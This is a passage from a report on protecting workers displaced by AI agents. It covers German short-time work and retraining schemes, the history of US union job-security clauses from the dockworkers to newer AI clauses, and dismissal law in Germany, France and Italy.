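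The pay of German workers exposed to AI could adjust in the same way. An insurer and its claims handlers might agree on smaller raises to keep jobs that are still worth doing at a lower wage. But if an AI agent does nearly all of the work for a few euros an hour, the handlers could not close the cost gap even by giving up every raise.

### When the work does not return

Hallmann (2023), in *Short-Time Work and the Unemployment Scar*, built a model that includes the skills and pay that people lose with their jobs. In the model, 1% of the labor force suddenly has no productive work. With short-time work, these people wait until their job recovers or ends, whereas without it they become unemployed at once and look for another job.

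Whether waiting is better depends on how quickly the unemployed find work, how much skill people lose in unemployment and on short time, how long they stay on short time, and whether their jobs come back. Hallmann set these values to match Germany around the financial crisis, when few people on short time went on to lose their jobs. In his main estimate, the scheme is worth about two thirds of a year's average output for each person it keeps out of unemployment. Experienced, well-paid workers gain the most because they have the most to lose.

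The gains from short-time work shrink when the old jobs do not return. They also shrink when firms can borrow easily, because those firms would keep their valuable workers anyway. Both conditions apply to a profitable insurer that replaces claims work with AI agents. Its claims handlers' knowledge of the firm is a reason to keep them only if it has other jobs for them.

An example with invented figures shows why it matters whether the job returns. Suppose a year of waiting costs €20,000 in work the handler could have done elsewhere. If her old job comes back, keeping her on avoids €40,000 in lost skills, lower pay and rehiring costs.

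| Chance that the job returns | Expected saving | Cost of waiting | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | €36,000 | €20,000 | €16,000 gain |
| 50% | €20,000 | €20,000 | None |
| 10% | €4,000 | €20,000 | €16,000 loss |

Nobody knows in advance how likely the agent is to prove unreliable, and short-time work, like redeployment, would keep the handlers available in case it does. This is the best argument for a brief subsidy when AI takes over work, but it weakens as the employer learns what the agent can do.

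Kagerl summarizes a study by Giupponi and Landais that used the eligibility rules of Italy's short-time work scheme to estimate its effect on firms during a long crisis. The scheme raised employment considerably while firms were using it, but the effect vanished soon after they stopped. Giupponi and Landais also warn that in a lasting crisis the subsidy can keep workers from moving to better firms. In Switzerland, by contrast, the jobs remained after the subsidy ended.

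### German programs for permanent change

Germany has a separate allowance for permanent losses of work, the transfer short-time allowance (*Transferkurzarbeitergeld*), whereas the ordinary scheme covers only temporary ones. It pays the same rates of 60% and 67% for at most 12 months, and the government cannot extend that limit.

The employer moves the surplus workers into a separate unit, typically an outside "transfer company" that employs them for up to a year while they look for work. During that time the employer must suggest vacancies to them and should offer training to those who need it. The employer and works council must get advice from the Federal Employment Agency before they decide to use the allowance, usually while they negotiate a compensation plan.

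According to the parliament's research service, the aim is to keep people employed somewhere rather than to keep their old jobs. A handler who joins a transfer company gets more time and help than one who goes straight into unemployment, but she has usually left the insurer for good. If the insurer cuts 500 posts this way, it can say it made no compulsory layoffs, even though 500 people have to find new employers.

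The transfer allowance is a small program. Kagerl describes the ordinary scheme as much larger than both the transfer allowance and the third type of short-time work, which covers bad weather in industries such as construction.

Germany's qualification allowance (*Qualifizierungsgeld*), introduced in April 2024, is closer to redeployment than short-time work is. It replaces the same 60% or 67% of lost net pay while employees retrain for a lasting job with their present employer, which pays for the course. Under the original rules, structural change had to create a need for training among at least a fifth of the staff, or a tenth in firms with fewer than 250 employees. The firm also generally needed an agreement with its union or works council, but it did not need to have a temporary shortage of work. The allowance suits an insurer that wants to retrain claims handlers as fraud investigators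 and has enough investigator jobs for them.

An older program pays part of the cost of employees' courses and part of their wages while they attend. Small firms pay the smallest share of the course fees, or none. Entries into subsidized training for employees rose 19% to about 67,200 in the year to September 2025, according to the Bundesagentur für Arbeit's annual report. That is about 0.2% of the roughly 33 million employees covered by short-time work. In the slower of Levy Yeyati's two scenarios, AI displacement peaks at 2.6% of the workforce a year, which would be more than 850,000 people in a group of that size.

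Training after a job loss can help too. The agency compared unemployed people who finished short vocational courses in 2024 with similar people who took part later or not at all. Six months on, 56% of those who took courses had regular, unsubsidized jobs, compared with 44% of the comparison group. Some of that 12-point difference may reflect motivation, which the records do not capture. The difference is larger than any effect Brinkmann and colleagues found for extending short-time work, although the groups are very different.

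### The dispute over the 24-month limit

German industry is now a test of how well short-time work functions in a lasting decline. When the government kept the 24-month limit on short-time work for 2026, it cited a weak economy and geopolitical risks. Fitzenberger and colleagues, at the Federal Employment Agency's research institute, opposed the decision. They argue that much of the weakness is structural, because energy costs are high and Chinese competitors have caught up technically, and that a long subsidy may keep workers in jobs with no future.

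The trade union confederation DGB supported the longer limit because it lets firms plan ahead and keeps jobs and know-how. The employers' confederation BDA accepted short-time work for temporary slumps but said in *Kurzarbeitergeld löst keine strukturellen Probleme* (2025) that it could not solve structural problems. The BDA also complained of the cost to unemployment insurance. The insurance fund's deficit of €4.6 billion in 2025 used up its last €3.2 billion of reserves, and the federal government lent it the rest.

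The Bundesagentur für Arbeit found the extension understandable but wanted firms to use the time more for training (*Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf einer Vierten Verordnung über die Bezugsdauer für das Kurzarbeitergeld*, 2025). In the summer and fall of 2020, only 5% of workers on short time and 10% of the firms used the idle hours for vocational training, according to Fitzenberger and colleagues. The pandemic made courses harder to run, but even between early 2022 and mid-2024, few firms took up the state's offer to refund part of their social security contributions if they trained people.

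Fitzenberger and colleagues suggest making training a condition of the subsidy after about six months and charging firms more the longer they use it. They also suggest "experience rating", under which heavy users pay higher contributions in good years. A firm that automates profitably would then repay part of its subsidy. Spain has encouraged workers on short time to move to other employers, but nobody has good evidence yet on how well such rules work.

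The German government also plans to let employees try out a job at another firm without giving up their old one, as dpa-AFX reported in *Beschäftigte sollen leichter neue Jobs erproben können* (2026). A separate proposal would let an EU fund help workers who are about to lose their jobs at restructuring firms. The European Parliament completed its first reading in April 2026, according to Rat der Europäischen Union, *Vorschlag für eine Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates zur Änderung* (2026). Both ideas would help people move before they become unemployed, which is better than waiting for work that will not return.

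### Short-time work for jobs lost to AI

In the earlier example, AI agents take over the work of 1,000 of a firm's 2,000 claims handlers, and attrition and redeployment absorb 320 posts a year. If the law extended short-time work to cover these workers, the firm would still have 680 surplus posts after 12 months and 360 after 24. At the example's pay rates, two years of allowances would cost the insurance fund roughly €20 million. The firm would pay about as much in contributions on the idle hours, which is far less than it would pay in full wages.

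The two years could be valuable to the 640 people whose posts disappeared gradually, or to those who would otherwise have lost their jobs in the first month. The other 360 would face the same choice between moving and leaving, only later. The public would also have paid part of a profitable firm's cost of automating. A firm that expects this help has less reason to install agents in stages, so the subsidy could speed up the loss of work.

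Short-time work could spread departures over several years and so shorten the queue for retraining that Levy Yeyati models, a benefit that studies of single firms miss. It would help much more if people on half hours spent the other half learning new work, which few have done so far.

Some proposals would shorten the working week for everyone instead. In October 2025, US Senator Bernie Sanders called for a 32-hour week with no loss of pay in a report on AI and jobs. A permanent 32-hour week would avoid the main weakness of short-time work, which depends on the old tasks coming back. The United States also has short-time work, but Hallmann notes that it is less generous than Germany's and reaches far fewer workers.

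However, the employer bears the cost. Someone who earns $1,200 for 40 hours costs $30 an hour. If she works 32 hours for the same pay, she costs $37.50 an hour, or 25% more. If AI agents take over exactly a fifth of every employee's work, the firm produces as much as before with the same staff and wage bill. The workers get the whole gain as free time, and the firm pays for the agents without saving any money.

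AI rarely affects everyone equally. With a 32-hour week, the illustrative firm's claims group would need 1,250 people instead of the 1,000 it would need at 40 hours, which leaves a surplus of 750. The shorter week would also raise the number of people needed in other departments from 8,000 to 10,000. If displaced handlers can fill a quarter of those 2,000 openings, 500 of the 750 have jobs immediately, and attrition and ordinary vacancies could absorb most of the rest within a year.

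The shorter week would therefore protect nearly all the handlers and create jobs for outsiders. But the firm would employ 11,250 people at full weekly pay, and its wage bill would be 12.5% higher than before the agents arrived, whereas automation alone would have cut it by 10%. People may get more done per hour in a shorter week, but they would need to produce 25% more per hour to eliminate the extra cost. A firm whose competitors kept the 40-hour week could not afford this for long, and a public subsidy to cover it would have to be permanent.

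## What have union job-security clauses protected?

A job-security clause in a union contract, unlike short-time work, does not depend on the lost work coming back. American dockworkers, newspaper printers and postal workers won such protection between 1960 and 1978, as their employers mechanized. Most covered workers left through retirement or buyouts rather than layoffs. The jobs themselves lasted only where demand for the work grew. Since 2025, unions have also negotiated clauses about AI, but most of these promise much less.

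### What the clauses require

| Clause | What the employer must do | What it can still do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice and bargaining | Warn the union and negotiate before it installs new technology | Usually, install the technology once talks are over | New York hotels, 2026 |
| Ban on layoffs caused by technology | Keep workers whose tasks a machine takes over | Lay people off for other reasons, leave posts empty | A Washington bookshop, 2026 |
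| Cuts by attrition only | Wait for covered workers to leave | Leave every vacated post empty | West Coast docks, 1973 |
| First claim on other jobs | Follow seniority when it moves or recalls workers | Lay people off if it has no openings | A New York university's food service, 2026 |
| Guaranteed income | Pay for a minimum number of hours | Use fewer hours of work | West Coast docks, 1960 |
| Severance or buyouts | Pay workers who leave | Eliminate their posts | Washington Post printers, from 1974 |

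Whom a clause covers matters as much as its type. Many clauses protect only people who were on the payroll on a certain date, so the employer's obligation shrinks each year as those people leave. Some clauses forbid only layoffs caused by new technology, rather than all layoffs, and the union then has to show that technology was the cause.

Carmakers have signed some of the strongest guarantees, including General Motors' Jobs Bank and Volkswagen's ban on compulsory layoffs. The section *What happens when there is no job left to move into?* covers them.

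### The dockworkers' bargain of 1960

Until 1960, work rules in US Pacific ports limited the size of each crane load, fixed the number of men in a gang and sometimes made dockworkers handle the same cargo twice. That October their union, the ILWU, gave up most of these rules in exchange for money. The terms are in the *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) from the Pacific Maritime Association (PMA), which bargains for the employers.

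The employers gained the right to use labor-saving machines, change work methods and hire only the men they needed. Gangs for ordinary loose cargo kept a minimum of eight or nine men. If the two sides could not agree on the crew size for a new method, the employer could start with the number it chose while the dispute went through the contract's grievance procedure.

In return, the employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million. The fund would top up a dockworker's pay if new methods, rather than slack trade, cut his hours below an agreed level. It would also pay for early retirement and other benefits. It covered only men who were already "fully registered", meaning on the ports' senior list. If the money ran short, the benefits would shrink in proportion, so the workers bore the risk that machines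 would come faster than planned.

At first the dockworkers hardly needed the guarantee. The ports boomed, largely because of the Vietnam War, and the fund still held $13 million when the agreement ended in 1966, according to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*. The union voted to use this money to give 10,000 full-time dockworkers bonuses of $1,200 each. The next agreement dropped the guarantee of 35 hours' pay a week.

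The timing was unlucky, because shipping lines were about to put much more of their cargo in containers. Containers cut the dock labor for a ship from 11,088 hours to about 850, according to Waterfront Action. In July 1971 about 15,000 dockworkers went on strike, mainly over containers, and closed the coast's ports for a total of 134 days. It was the longest dock strike in US history at the time, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1974).

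The strikers won a new guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week for fully registered men and 18 hours for those on the junior list, though the employers capped the guarantee's cost at $5.2 million a year. They also won a tax on containers that other workers packed or unpacked near the ports, but a federal judge ruled it illegal within months. In 1973 the employers promised 13,000 dockworkers that the registered workforce would shrink only through normal attrition, unless both sides agreed otherwise.

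By then the list had already shrunk by 10%, from 16,002 registered workers in 1960 to 14,381 in 1970. On the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, where a different union represented dockworkers, the number fell by 35%, from 27,998 to 18,197. Both sets of figures come from a history by Fairley that Air Freight News quotes. The 1960 agreement is only one possible reason for the gap, since trade did not grow equally on every coast. Fairley also found that the average earnings of fully registered men on the West Coast rose by 90%, from $8,626 in 1970 to $16,410 in 1977. Over the same period, consumer prices rose by a little over half, and the men worked somewhat fewer hours.

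West Coast ports have 16,055 registered workers, according to PMA's *Contract Highlights*. That is about as many as in 1960, although the ports move far more cargo. Under a contract that runs to 2028, the union accepts that robots will replace some equipment operators. According to PMA, the union gets the work of maintaining and repairing cargo equipment in exchange, and the contract still guarantees a weekly income to eligible workers who cannot get full-time work. The union lost most of the hours of work on each ship but kept its claim to the remaining dock work, and trade grew enough to keep the number of registered workers near its 1960 level.

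### New York's newspaper printers

Newspaper printers had no such growth to rely on. They turned reporters' copy into metal type on Linotype machines, and computers could eventually do this without them. For almost a decade New York's printers used their bargaining power to keep the new equipment out. The Times first aimed to computerize typesetting in 1964, according to *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away*. But in 1965, with a 114-day strike still recent, the publishers gave the printers a veto over new automation equipment. The publishers soon regretted it, according to TIME's *Another Blackout in New York*.

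In July 1974, printers agreed to let The New York Times, the Daily News and other papers automate typesetting. In return, the papers effectively guaranteed the jobs of 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the Times, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. The last issue of the Times set by Linotype came out on July 2, 1978.

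The Times employed 1,200 union printers in 1960 and barely 300 after the union merged into a larger one in 1986, according to Bolshevik Tendency's *The Decline of the Printers Union* (2020). This Trotskyist group argues that attrition clauses guaranteed only that the union would keep shrinking, and that employers attacked it once it was weak. The group has a political case to make, but other accounts confirm the decline. The union's membership fell from about 120,000 in the late 1960s to about 45,000 by 1986, according to *Newspaper Union Survives 150 Years of Changes, Then All But Disappears* (2003), an article in the American Postal Workers Union's magazine.

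The same article follows the Washington Post's printers. In 1974 the paper had about 1,000 printers sharing some 700 regular posts. It guaranteed them jobs for life, and they let it phase in computers. About a fifth of those with regular posts took a buyout when they signed, which left about 800 printers. The paper offered more buyouts every two to three years. By October 1980, when the last Linotype page went to press, about 500 printers remained, and all had learned to cut and paste strips of film instead. The last ones took severance soon after their contract expired in late 2000.

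Between 1974 and 1980 the number of printers fell from 800 to 500, about 7.5% a year. That is close to the 8% annual departure rate in the illustrative firm, even though the Post was paying people to leave. Very few moved to other departments. The guarantee gave a printer who was 35 in 1974 work until he was 61, which covered most of his remaining career, but it did nothing for people who might have entered the trade after him. Paste-up also disappeared when editors began to lay out pages on screen, so retraining the printers for it had helped only temporarily.

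The printers probably could not have done better. Their veto had already kept computers out of New York's composing rooms for nine years, while publishers elsewhere broke unions or adopted early electronic typesetting. If the printers had held out much longer, they would have risked the papers' survival.

### The Postal Service's no-layoff clause

Postal workers got their protection from layoffs through an arbitrator. Federal law forbids them to strike, so arbitrators set the contract terms when their unions and the Postal Service cannot agree, as the Interest Arbitration Panel (2016) did for the American Postal Workers Union (APWU). In September 1978 the arbitrator James Healy barred the Postal Service from laying off anyone then in its regular workforce. Later hires would get the same protection after six years of continuous service, according to APWU (2010). The ban became Article 6 of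 that year's contracts, including APWU's *1978 National Agreement* (1978), which the clerks', letter carriers' and mail handlers' unions all signed.

Unlike the dockworkers' and printers' guarantees, the postal clause lets new employees earn protection and applies whatever the reason for a layoff. The covered group therefore does not die out, and the union never has to prove that a machine was responsible. Postal contracts deal with mechanization separately from layoffs. The mail handlers' contract for 2016 to 2019, NPMHU's *Agreement between United States Postal Service and National Postal Mail Handlers Union*, has an article on each.

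During the 1980s and 1990s, the Postal Service installed machines that read addresses and sort letters by bar code. Mail volume was growing, and the number of career employees also grew, peaking at about 800,000 in 1999. Volume peaked in 2006 and then fell as people sent fewer letters. By 2013 the Postal Service had fewer than 500,000 career employees. It made most of that cut through attrition and cash offers to retire, and filled some gaps with temporary and other non-career workers, whom the clause does not cover.

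The clause slowed the loss of career jobs but didn't prevent it. The career workforce shrank by nearly 40% while the clause was in force, although falling mail volume probably explains more of that drop than sorting machines do.

The unions had to keep making concessions in bargaining to retain this protection. In 2011 the Postal Service tried to remove the clause in contract talks and failed. The American Postal Workers Union's president said the union had conceded other points to keep it, according to *What Postal Service can't win from labor unions*. The Postal Service then asked Congress to override the clause, but Congress did not.

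### AI clauses since 2025

Most AI clauses require notice and bargaining. The contract for New York's hotel workers, which runs from July 2026 to June 2034, is one of the longest. Hotels could previously introduce new technology on their own, but they must now give the union 120 days' notice and bargain before making any change, according to the Hotel and Gaming Trades Council's *Industry Wide Agreement Contract Summary*. Las Vegas casino workers have also won advance notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026).

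The waiting period alone does little for displaced workers. In 120 days the illustrative firm can absorb about 105 of the 1,000 posts it wants to remove. The clause helps more if the union uses those months to bargain for retraining, severance or a limit on layoffs. Hotels have a reason to agree, because any delay postpones their savings, but a duty to bargain normally doesn't oblige either side to accept a proposal.

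ZeniMax, a Microsoft-owned video game company, agreed to similar terms with a union of more than 300 quality assurance testers in Maryland and Texas. According to the Communications Workers of America (CWA), the company must tell the union when its use of AI may affect members' work, and must bargain over the effects if asked. Speed Matters, CWA's news site, called this the first such agreement at a major US technology company. Its article *ZeniMax Workers United-CWA members ratify historic first contract* reports that the workers ratified their full contract in 2025, after more than two years of bargaining. More than 60 testers at Blizzard, another Microsoft studio, have since ratified a three-year contract with its own rules on AI, as NABET-CWA's *Nothing Stops a Blizzard* reports.

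ZeniMax also committed to using AI that increases workers' abilities without harming them. This is more a statement of purpose than a limit, because a tool that lets one tester do the work of two increases her abilities but also lets the company hire fewer testers.

The University of California's contract with UPTE, a union of technical and professional staff, goes further on layoffs. It covers 21,000 people, who approved it by 98% in November 2025 after four strikes, according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *UC Workers Ratify Best Contract Yet After Four Strikes* (2025). IT members say it protects them against "unilateral layoffs" in Tech Policy Press' *We Just Formed the Largest Tech Union in America*. Another 2,100 IT employees voted to join in 2026, bringing the IT group to 8,400. Their main reasons included layoff protection and the governance of AI, according to NABET-CWA's *IT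 Workers Join UPTE-CWA, Form Largest Tech Union in the Country*. Joining gives them the right to bargain over how the university deploys AI tools, according to UPTE's *2,100 UC tech workers launch the largest tech organizing drive*. A separate contract for other university staff bars the university from using AI to replace their professional judgment, according to UAW 4811's *Staff Contract Highlights*.

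The strictest ban covers seven booksellers at Solid State Books in Washington, D.C., who ratified a three-year contract in the summer of 2026. According to UFCW's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause* (2026), the shop may not dismiss, lay off or demote them, or cut their regular hours, "as a result of" bringing in AI or using more of it. The clause alone would let the shop cut jobs by leaving posts empty when people quit, but the contract also raises minimum staffing levels, which limits such cuts. Laid-off workers also have recall rights. The shop probably gave up little by agreeing to this, because AI agents can't yet do much of the work of selling books over a counter.

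In August 2025 a dining hall with AI ordering kiosks and a shop without cashiers opened at Iona University, near New York City. The food service workers' union found that even when nobody lost a job, managers reassigned people without regard to seniority, which led to further moves across the campus. The workers bargained for a new contract that protects seniority in such reassignments, according to UFCW's *Food Service Workers in New York Secure AI Protections With New Contract* (2026). Such rules can change who bears the loss, because a worker with 20 years' service may keep her shift and location while a newer colleague gets the worse job.

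Employers are bargaining over AI too, and attorneys told Bloomberg Government that companies want flexible contracts that confirm management's right to use new technology. Adam Forman, of the law firm Epstein Becker & Green, said that such employers would still have to notify the union and discuss the effects on the workforce. ZeniMax's workers won similar terms, which suggests that a basic notice clause constrains an employer little.

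### Hyundai's robots

Hyundai Motor's union in South Korea sought much more. In January 2026 it told the company that no new robots would enter the workplace without an agreement, according to Reuters' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026). Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid robot Atlas, and plans to use Atlas at its plant in Georgia, in the US, from 2028 and later at other factories. The union's demands for the year included guaranteed employment in the face of AI, and more than 86% of its members voted for a strike, according to Lee (2026), *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*.

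Hyundai Motor's unionized workers struck for 60 hours, including the union's first full-day strike in ten years. The company lost about 55,200 vehicles in production, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026), and estimates of its lost sales range from 1 trillion to 2.3 trillion won ($0.7 billion to $1.7 billion).

The settlement in late August raised pay and added bonuses and shares. Management promised to share its progress on technology openly with the union and to respond jointly to industry changes. Both sides accepted that robots and AI are unavoidable. Hyundai also agreed to hire 500 production workers in Korea, 200 in the second half of 2027 and 300 in 2028 (Financial News, *Hyundai Motor labor and management reach tentative wage agreement after 111 days*, 2026). The two sides presented these jobs as an answer to workers' fears about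 automation (Lee, *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*, 2026). The published terms included no guarantee of employment and no limit on robots.

Analysts interpret the deal as a trade between the speed of automation and job security (권 and 황, 2026, *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*). That trade would be modest, because 500 hires equal 1.3% of the union's 39,638 members (Choi, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union approves tentative wage agreement, with 61.55% in favor*). If members' ages were spread evenly over a 40-year career, about 1,000 would retire each year, and the new hires would replace about a quarter of those who left over two years. The workforce could still shrink considerably without a layoff, and Korean law already makes layoffs difficult.

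Only 61.55% voted in favor. But unlike the other clauses, a hiring commitment creates openings for entrants. The union and company can also verify it by counting hires.

### Proving that AI caused a layoff

Under a clause like the bookshop's, a union that objects to a layoff files a grievance. If talks with management fail, the union can usually take the case to arbitration, where a neutral person accepted by both sides decides whether the employer broke the contract. In layoff disputes, the union usually has to prove its case.

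Causes are hard to separate when work is changing for several reasons at once. Suppose an insurer has 100 claims handlers and a clause that bans layoffs "as a result of" AI. In one year, claims fall by 10% and AI agents take over the work of ten more handlers, so the insurer needs 80. Ten people leave on their own, and the insurer lays off ten more, blaming the drop in claims. The union replies that without the agents, the departures would have covered that drop. The insurer can answer that without the drop, the departures would have covered the jobs lost to the agents. Both are right, so the words "as a result of" don't settle whether the clause bans the layoffs.

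The union would look for evidence of who or what did the handlers' tasks after they left, and of how soon the layoffs followed the agents' arrival. It might also find internal budgets that counted the handlers' wages as savings from the software. US labor law generally requires a private employer to give the union information it needs to pursue a grievance. Statements to investors can also help. An employer that publicly attributes job cuts to AI has conceded what the union needs to show, so employers with such clauses have a reason to name other causes. This makes announced reasons, such as those Challenger, Gray & Christmas tallies, less reliable for unionized firms.

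Employers also benefit from delaying layoffs. An insurer can install AI agents, keep its claims handlers for a year with less to do, and lay them off in the next slump.

Negotiators can avoid most of this argument over causes when they write the clause. The postal clause applies whatever the cause of a layoff. The dockworkers' 1973 attrition rule also didn't require anyone to trace a lost job to a container. A union that can't win such broad protection could ask for a presumption that new software caused any layoff within, say, two years of its introduction, unless the employer proves otherwise. Notice clauses are easier to enforce than bans on layoffs, because the union only has to show that the employer introduced a covered tool without notice.

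### The Politico case and what an arbitrator can order

The first prominent American arbitration over AI depended on that kind of evidence. Journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News ratified their first contract in 2024. It requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect people's duties or could lead to layoffs. When the company uses AI to gather news, a person must oversee it and the result must meet Politico's ethical standards.

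In 2024 POLITICO launched two AI tools without notice. One published live summaries of the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate on the homepage, with no human editing. The other let paying subscribers generate reports of about 500 words, which drew on journalists' work and contained what the arbitrator called "glaring errors". In November 2025 the arbitrator ruled that both tools broke the contract, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). This account comes from the journalists' union, which won the case, but its quotations from the ruling leave little doubt about the result.

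The ruling came 15 months after the union filed its first grievance in August 2024. The company and the union then negotiated over a remedy for several more months. In 2026 the company agreed to shut down the report tool and not to revive the summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026).

The union proved that the company gave no notice and let unedited text appear, both of which were on record. It did not have to show that anyone had lost work. Errors in the summaries strengthened the case because the contract set standards for quality as well as procedure. A more accurate tool, introduced with 60 days' notice and an editor checking its output, could satisfy the clause and still reduce the number of journalists Politico needs. The union said it represented more than 270 journalists in its 2025 announcement and more than 225 in its 2026 announcement.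 It did not explain the difference in either one, and the remedy would not have prevented it.

Arbitrators get their authority from the contract, and most contracts forbid them to add to its terms. If a layoff breaks the contract, an arbitrator can normally order the employer to reinstate the worker and pay her lost wages. If the employer skipped a required step, such as notice, the arbitrator can order it to go back and bargain, and may be able to order it to withdraw the tool in the meantime. If a clause promises only talks, the arbitrator usually can't order the employer to keep a job forever. Reinstatement is also an awkward remedy when software has taken over the work, because the worker may have nothing to do.

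An employer may also refuse to comply with an arbitrator's decision. In 2025 union leaders urged Portland State University in Oregon to follow an arbitrator's decision in a dispute with its faculty union. According to OPB's *National and state labor leaders call on Portland State University* (2025), the union could ask the arbitrator to clarify her award within 90 days or file a complaint with the state's Employment Relations Board, which can take years to decide. Gordon Lafer, who has spent 30 years in the labor movement, told OPB that he had never heard of an employer refusing to comply. Most employers do comply, but a worker who loses her job may wait more than a year for an arbitrator's decision.

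### Who has a union contract

Unions represented about 16.5 million US workers, or 11.2%, in 2025, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*. The share was about 36% in education, training and library jobs, but only 4.4% in computer occupations and 1.1% in finance. The claims handler in the running example is therefore very unlikely to have a contract that limits her employer's use of AI.

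AI clauses are spreading mostly where unions were already strong. CWA's *It's in Your Contract* lists 58 NewsGuild contracts with AI terms, and the guild's president later put the number between 85 and 90. Journalism is a small occupation, though, and many of these contracts cover a single newsroom.

The dockworkers and printers could shut down their employers by striking, a power most office workers lack. A strike by 15,000 dockworkers could close every major port on a coast, and a newspaper could not publish without printers to set its type. An insurer whose AI agents already handle most claims could keep operating through a strike by its remaining claims handlers. A union therefore has the most bargaining power before AI agents can do its members' work, which is also when those members are least likely to think they need a job-security clause.

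## What happens when there is no job left to move into?

Most office workers have no union clause. If AI agents take over their work, what happens to them depends on dismissal law and on anything their employer has promised. US employers can usually lay people off without first looking for another job for them. Germany and France require employers to look, but only among posts that already exist. Employers that promised no layoffs and then ran out of posts have paid people who had no work, bought them out, dropped the promise, or cut hours and pay.

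### Germany: a vacant post anywhere in the company

Germany's Dismissal Protection Act covers employees with more than six months' service, generally in workplaces with more than ten staff. According to the text published by the Bundesagentur für Arbeit, a dismissal for business reasons is valid only if urgent operational requirements rule out keeping the employee. It is also invalid if the employee could do another job at the same workplace or elsewhere in the company.

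The case that best shows the limits of this rule concerns a woman who had worked for a textile company since 1973, finishing and packing bandages. In 2011 the company decided to move her site's production to its Czech plant, more than 800 kilometers away. It dismissed her without severance, although by her account the business was still profitable. The Bundesarbeitsgericht (2013), the federal labor court, upheld the dismissal.

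The court overrules a decision to reorganize only if it is obviously unreasonable or arbitrary, but it does check that the employer carried out the plan and that the worker's labor is really no longer needed. Before dismissing her, the employer must offer any suitable vacancy, even one on much worse terms, because she decides whether to accept it. Only extreme cases, such as work far below her level, are exempt. The duty normally covers only jobs in Germany, so the company did not have to offer her one in the Czech plant. The court also pointed out that the Act protects jobs and does not entitle people to compensation. Severance usually comes from a plan that the works council negotiates.

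Other rulings by the same court narrow the search further:

- The employer need not look in other companies of the same corporate group, according to a 2012 ruling in Haufe's *Betriebsbedingte Kündigung. Betriebsratsanhörung. Restmandat*. There are exceptions, for example if another group company has agreed to take the worker or her contract provides for such transfers. Her employer must then usually have a decisive say over the move.
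- It need not offer a vacancy that would be a promotion, or dismiss a colleague to free a post, under a 1990 ruling in Haufe's *Grenzen der Versetzungspflicht und der sozialen Auswahl*.
- It must consider reasonable retraining, but not if no suitable post is free and none is reasonably certain to be free when the course ends. That is the 1991 ruling in Haufe's *Personenbedingte Kündigung*, which left open how long or expensive a course can be.
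- It need not give up or modify a reorganization to keep its staff, even those whose collective agreement rules out ordinary dismissal, as the court held in a 2015 ruling that Haufe also reprints.

An insurer that gave its claims work to AI agents would probably have little trouble defending that decision, but defending a particular dismissal could be harder. In April 2026 a regional appeal court, the LArbG Nürnberg (2026), rejected an employer's appeal in a case unrelated to AI. For a dismissal to stand, the need for the work must have disappeared completely and permanently, and handing the tasks to other people isn't enough. If agents do 60% of a claims handler's job and her colleagues absorb the rest, the insurer would have to show that those colleagues have time for it.

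In the illustrative firm, the duty achieves little when work disappears suddenly. If the firm installs all its AI agents at once, it has 1,000 surplus claims handlers. During a three-month notice period, about 40 of them leave anyway, and about 40 openings they could fill come up elsewhere in the firm. The firm must offer them those openings, but it can dismiss the remaining 920 or so.

### France: the whole group, but inside the country

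French law requires a wider search. Under French Business Law's *Article L1233-4*, an employer may dismiss someone for economic reasons only after making every effort to train and adapt her, and only if it cannot place her in an available post. It must look for posts in France, both in its own company and in other companies in its group that could exchange staff with it. The statute, as quoted by Université Paris 1, defines the group as a parent and the companies it controls. These companies need not be in the same industry, as France's highest civil court confirmed in a ruling summarized by the bar council, the Conseil national des barreaux (2021).

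The employer must first look for a post in the same category. It can offer one in a lower category only if the employee expressly agrees. Offers must be precise and in writing. The law firm CMS, in *L'obligation de reclassement interne dans le cadre d'un licenciement économique collectif*, describes the redeployment duty as a frequent source of lawsuits.

Under French Business Law's *Article L1233-71*, employers with at least 1,000 employees must also offer and pay for redeployment leave for each person they plan to dismiss. The leave can include a skills assessment, training and help with the job search. Like Germany's transfer companies, it prepares people for work elsewhere and does not create a post for them at their old employer.

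A French insurance group with a bank and a property company would therefore have to look for openings in all three, whereas a German one would usually only have to look within the insurer. The wider search raises *m* in the no-layoff condition, the share of openings that displaced workers can fill. But neither law creates openings, and a group that has automated office work in all its companies may have no suitable ones.

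### The Rome designer

An Italian court upheld the dismissal of a worker whose tasks partly went to AI (Tribunale di Roma, 2025). A cybersecurity company hired her as a junior graphic designer in March 2022 and dismissed her in May 2023. In between, the company ran short of money after expected investment did not arrive. It faced eviction for unpaid rent, cut staff and concentrated on its two main software products. The marketing manager began to use AI tools, which he testified were good, cheap and fast, and increasingly did the designer's work himself.

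The judge applied a test that predates AI. An employer may remove a post it no longer needs if the business reason is genuine and caused the dismissal. It must also prove that it had no other job for the worker, by showing that every suitable post was filled and that it hired nobody for a reasonable time afterward. The company met both conditions. Its remaining jobs were for software developers and security analysts, and the designer had no experience in either field. She had found another design job by February 2024.

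The financial crisis therefore justified the dismissal, and AI only made it easier to manage without her. The judgment is weak evidence of how the court would treat a profitable company that simply preferred the software. But it does show that a duty to search for another job gives workers little protection when the vacancies need different skills. For that reason, the lawyer Presutto (2026) argues in *Licenziamento e automazione intelligente* that Italy should turn the duty to redeploy into a duty to retrain.

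### Chinese rulings on replacement by AI

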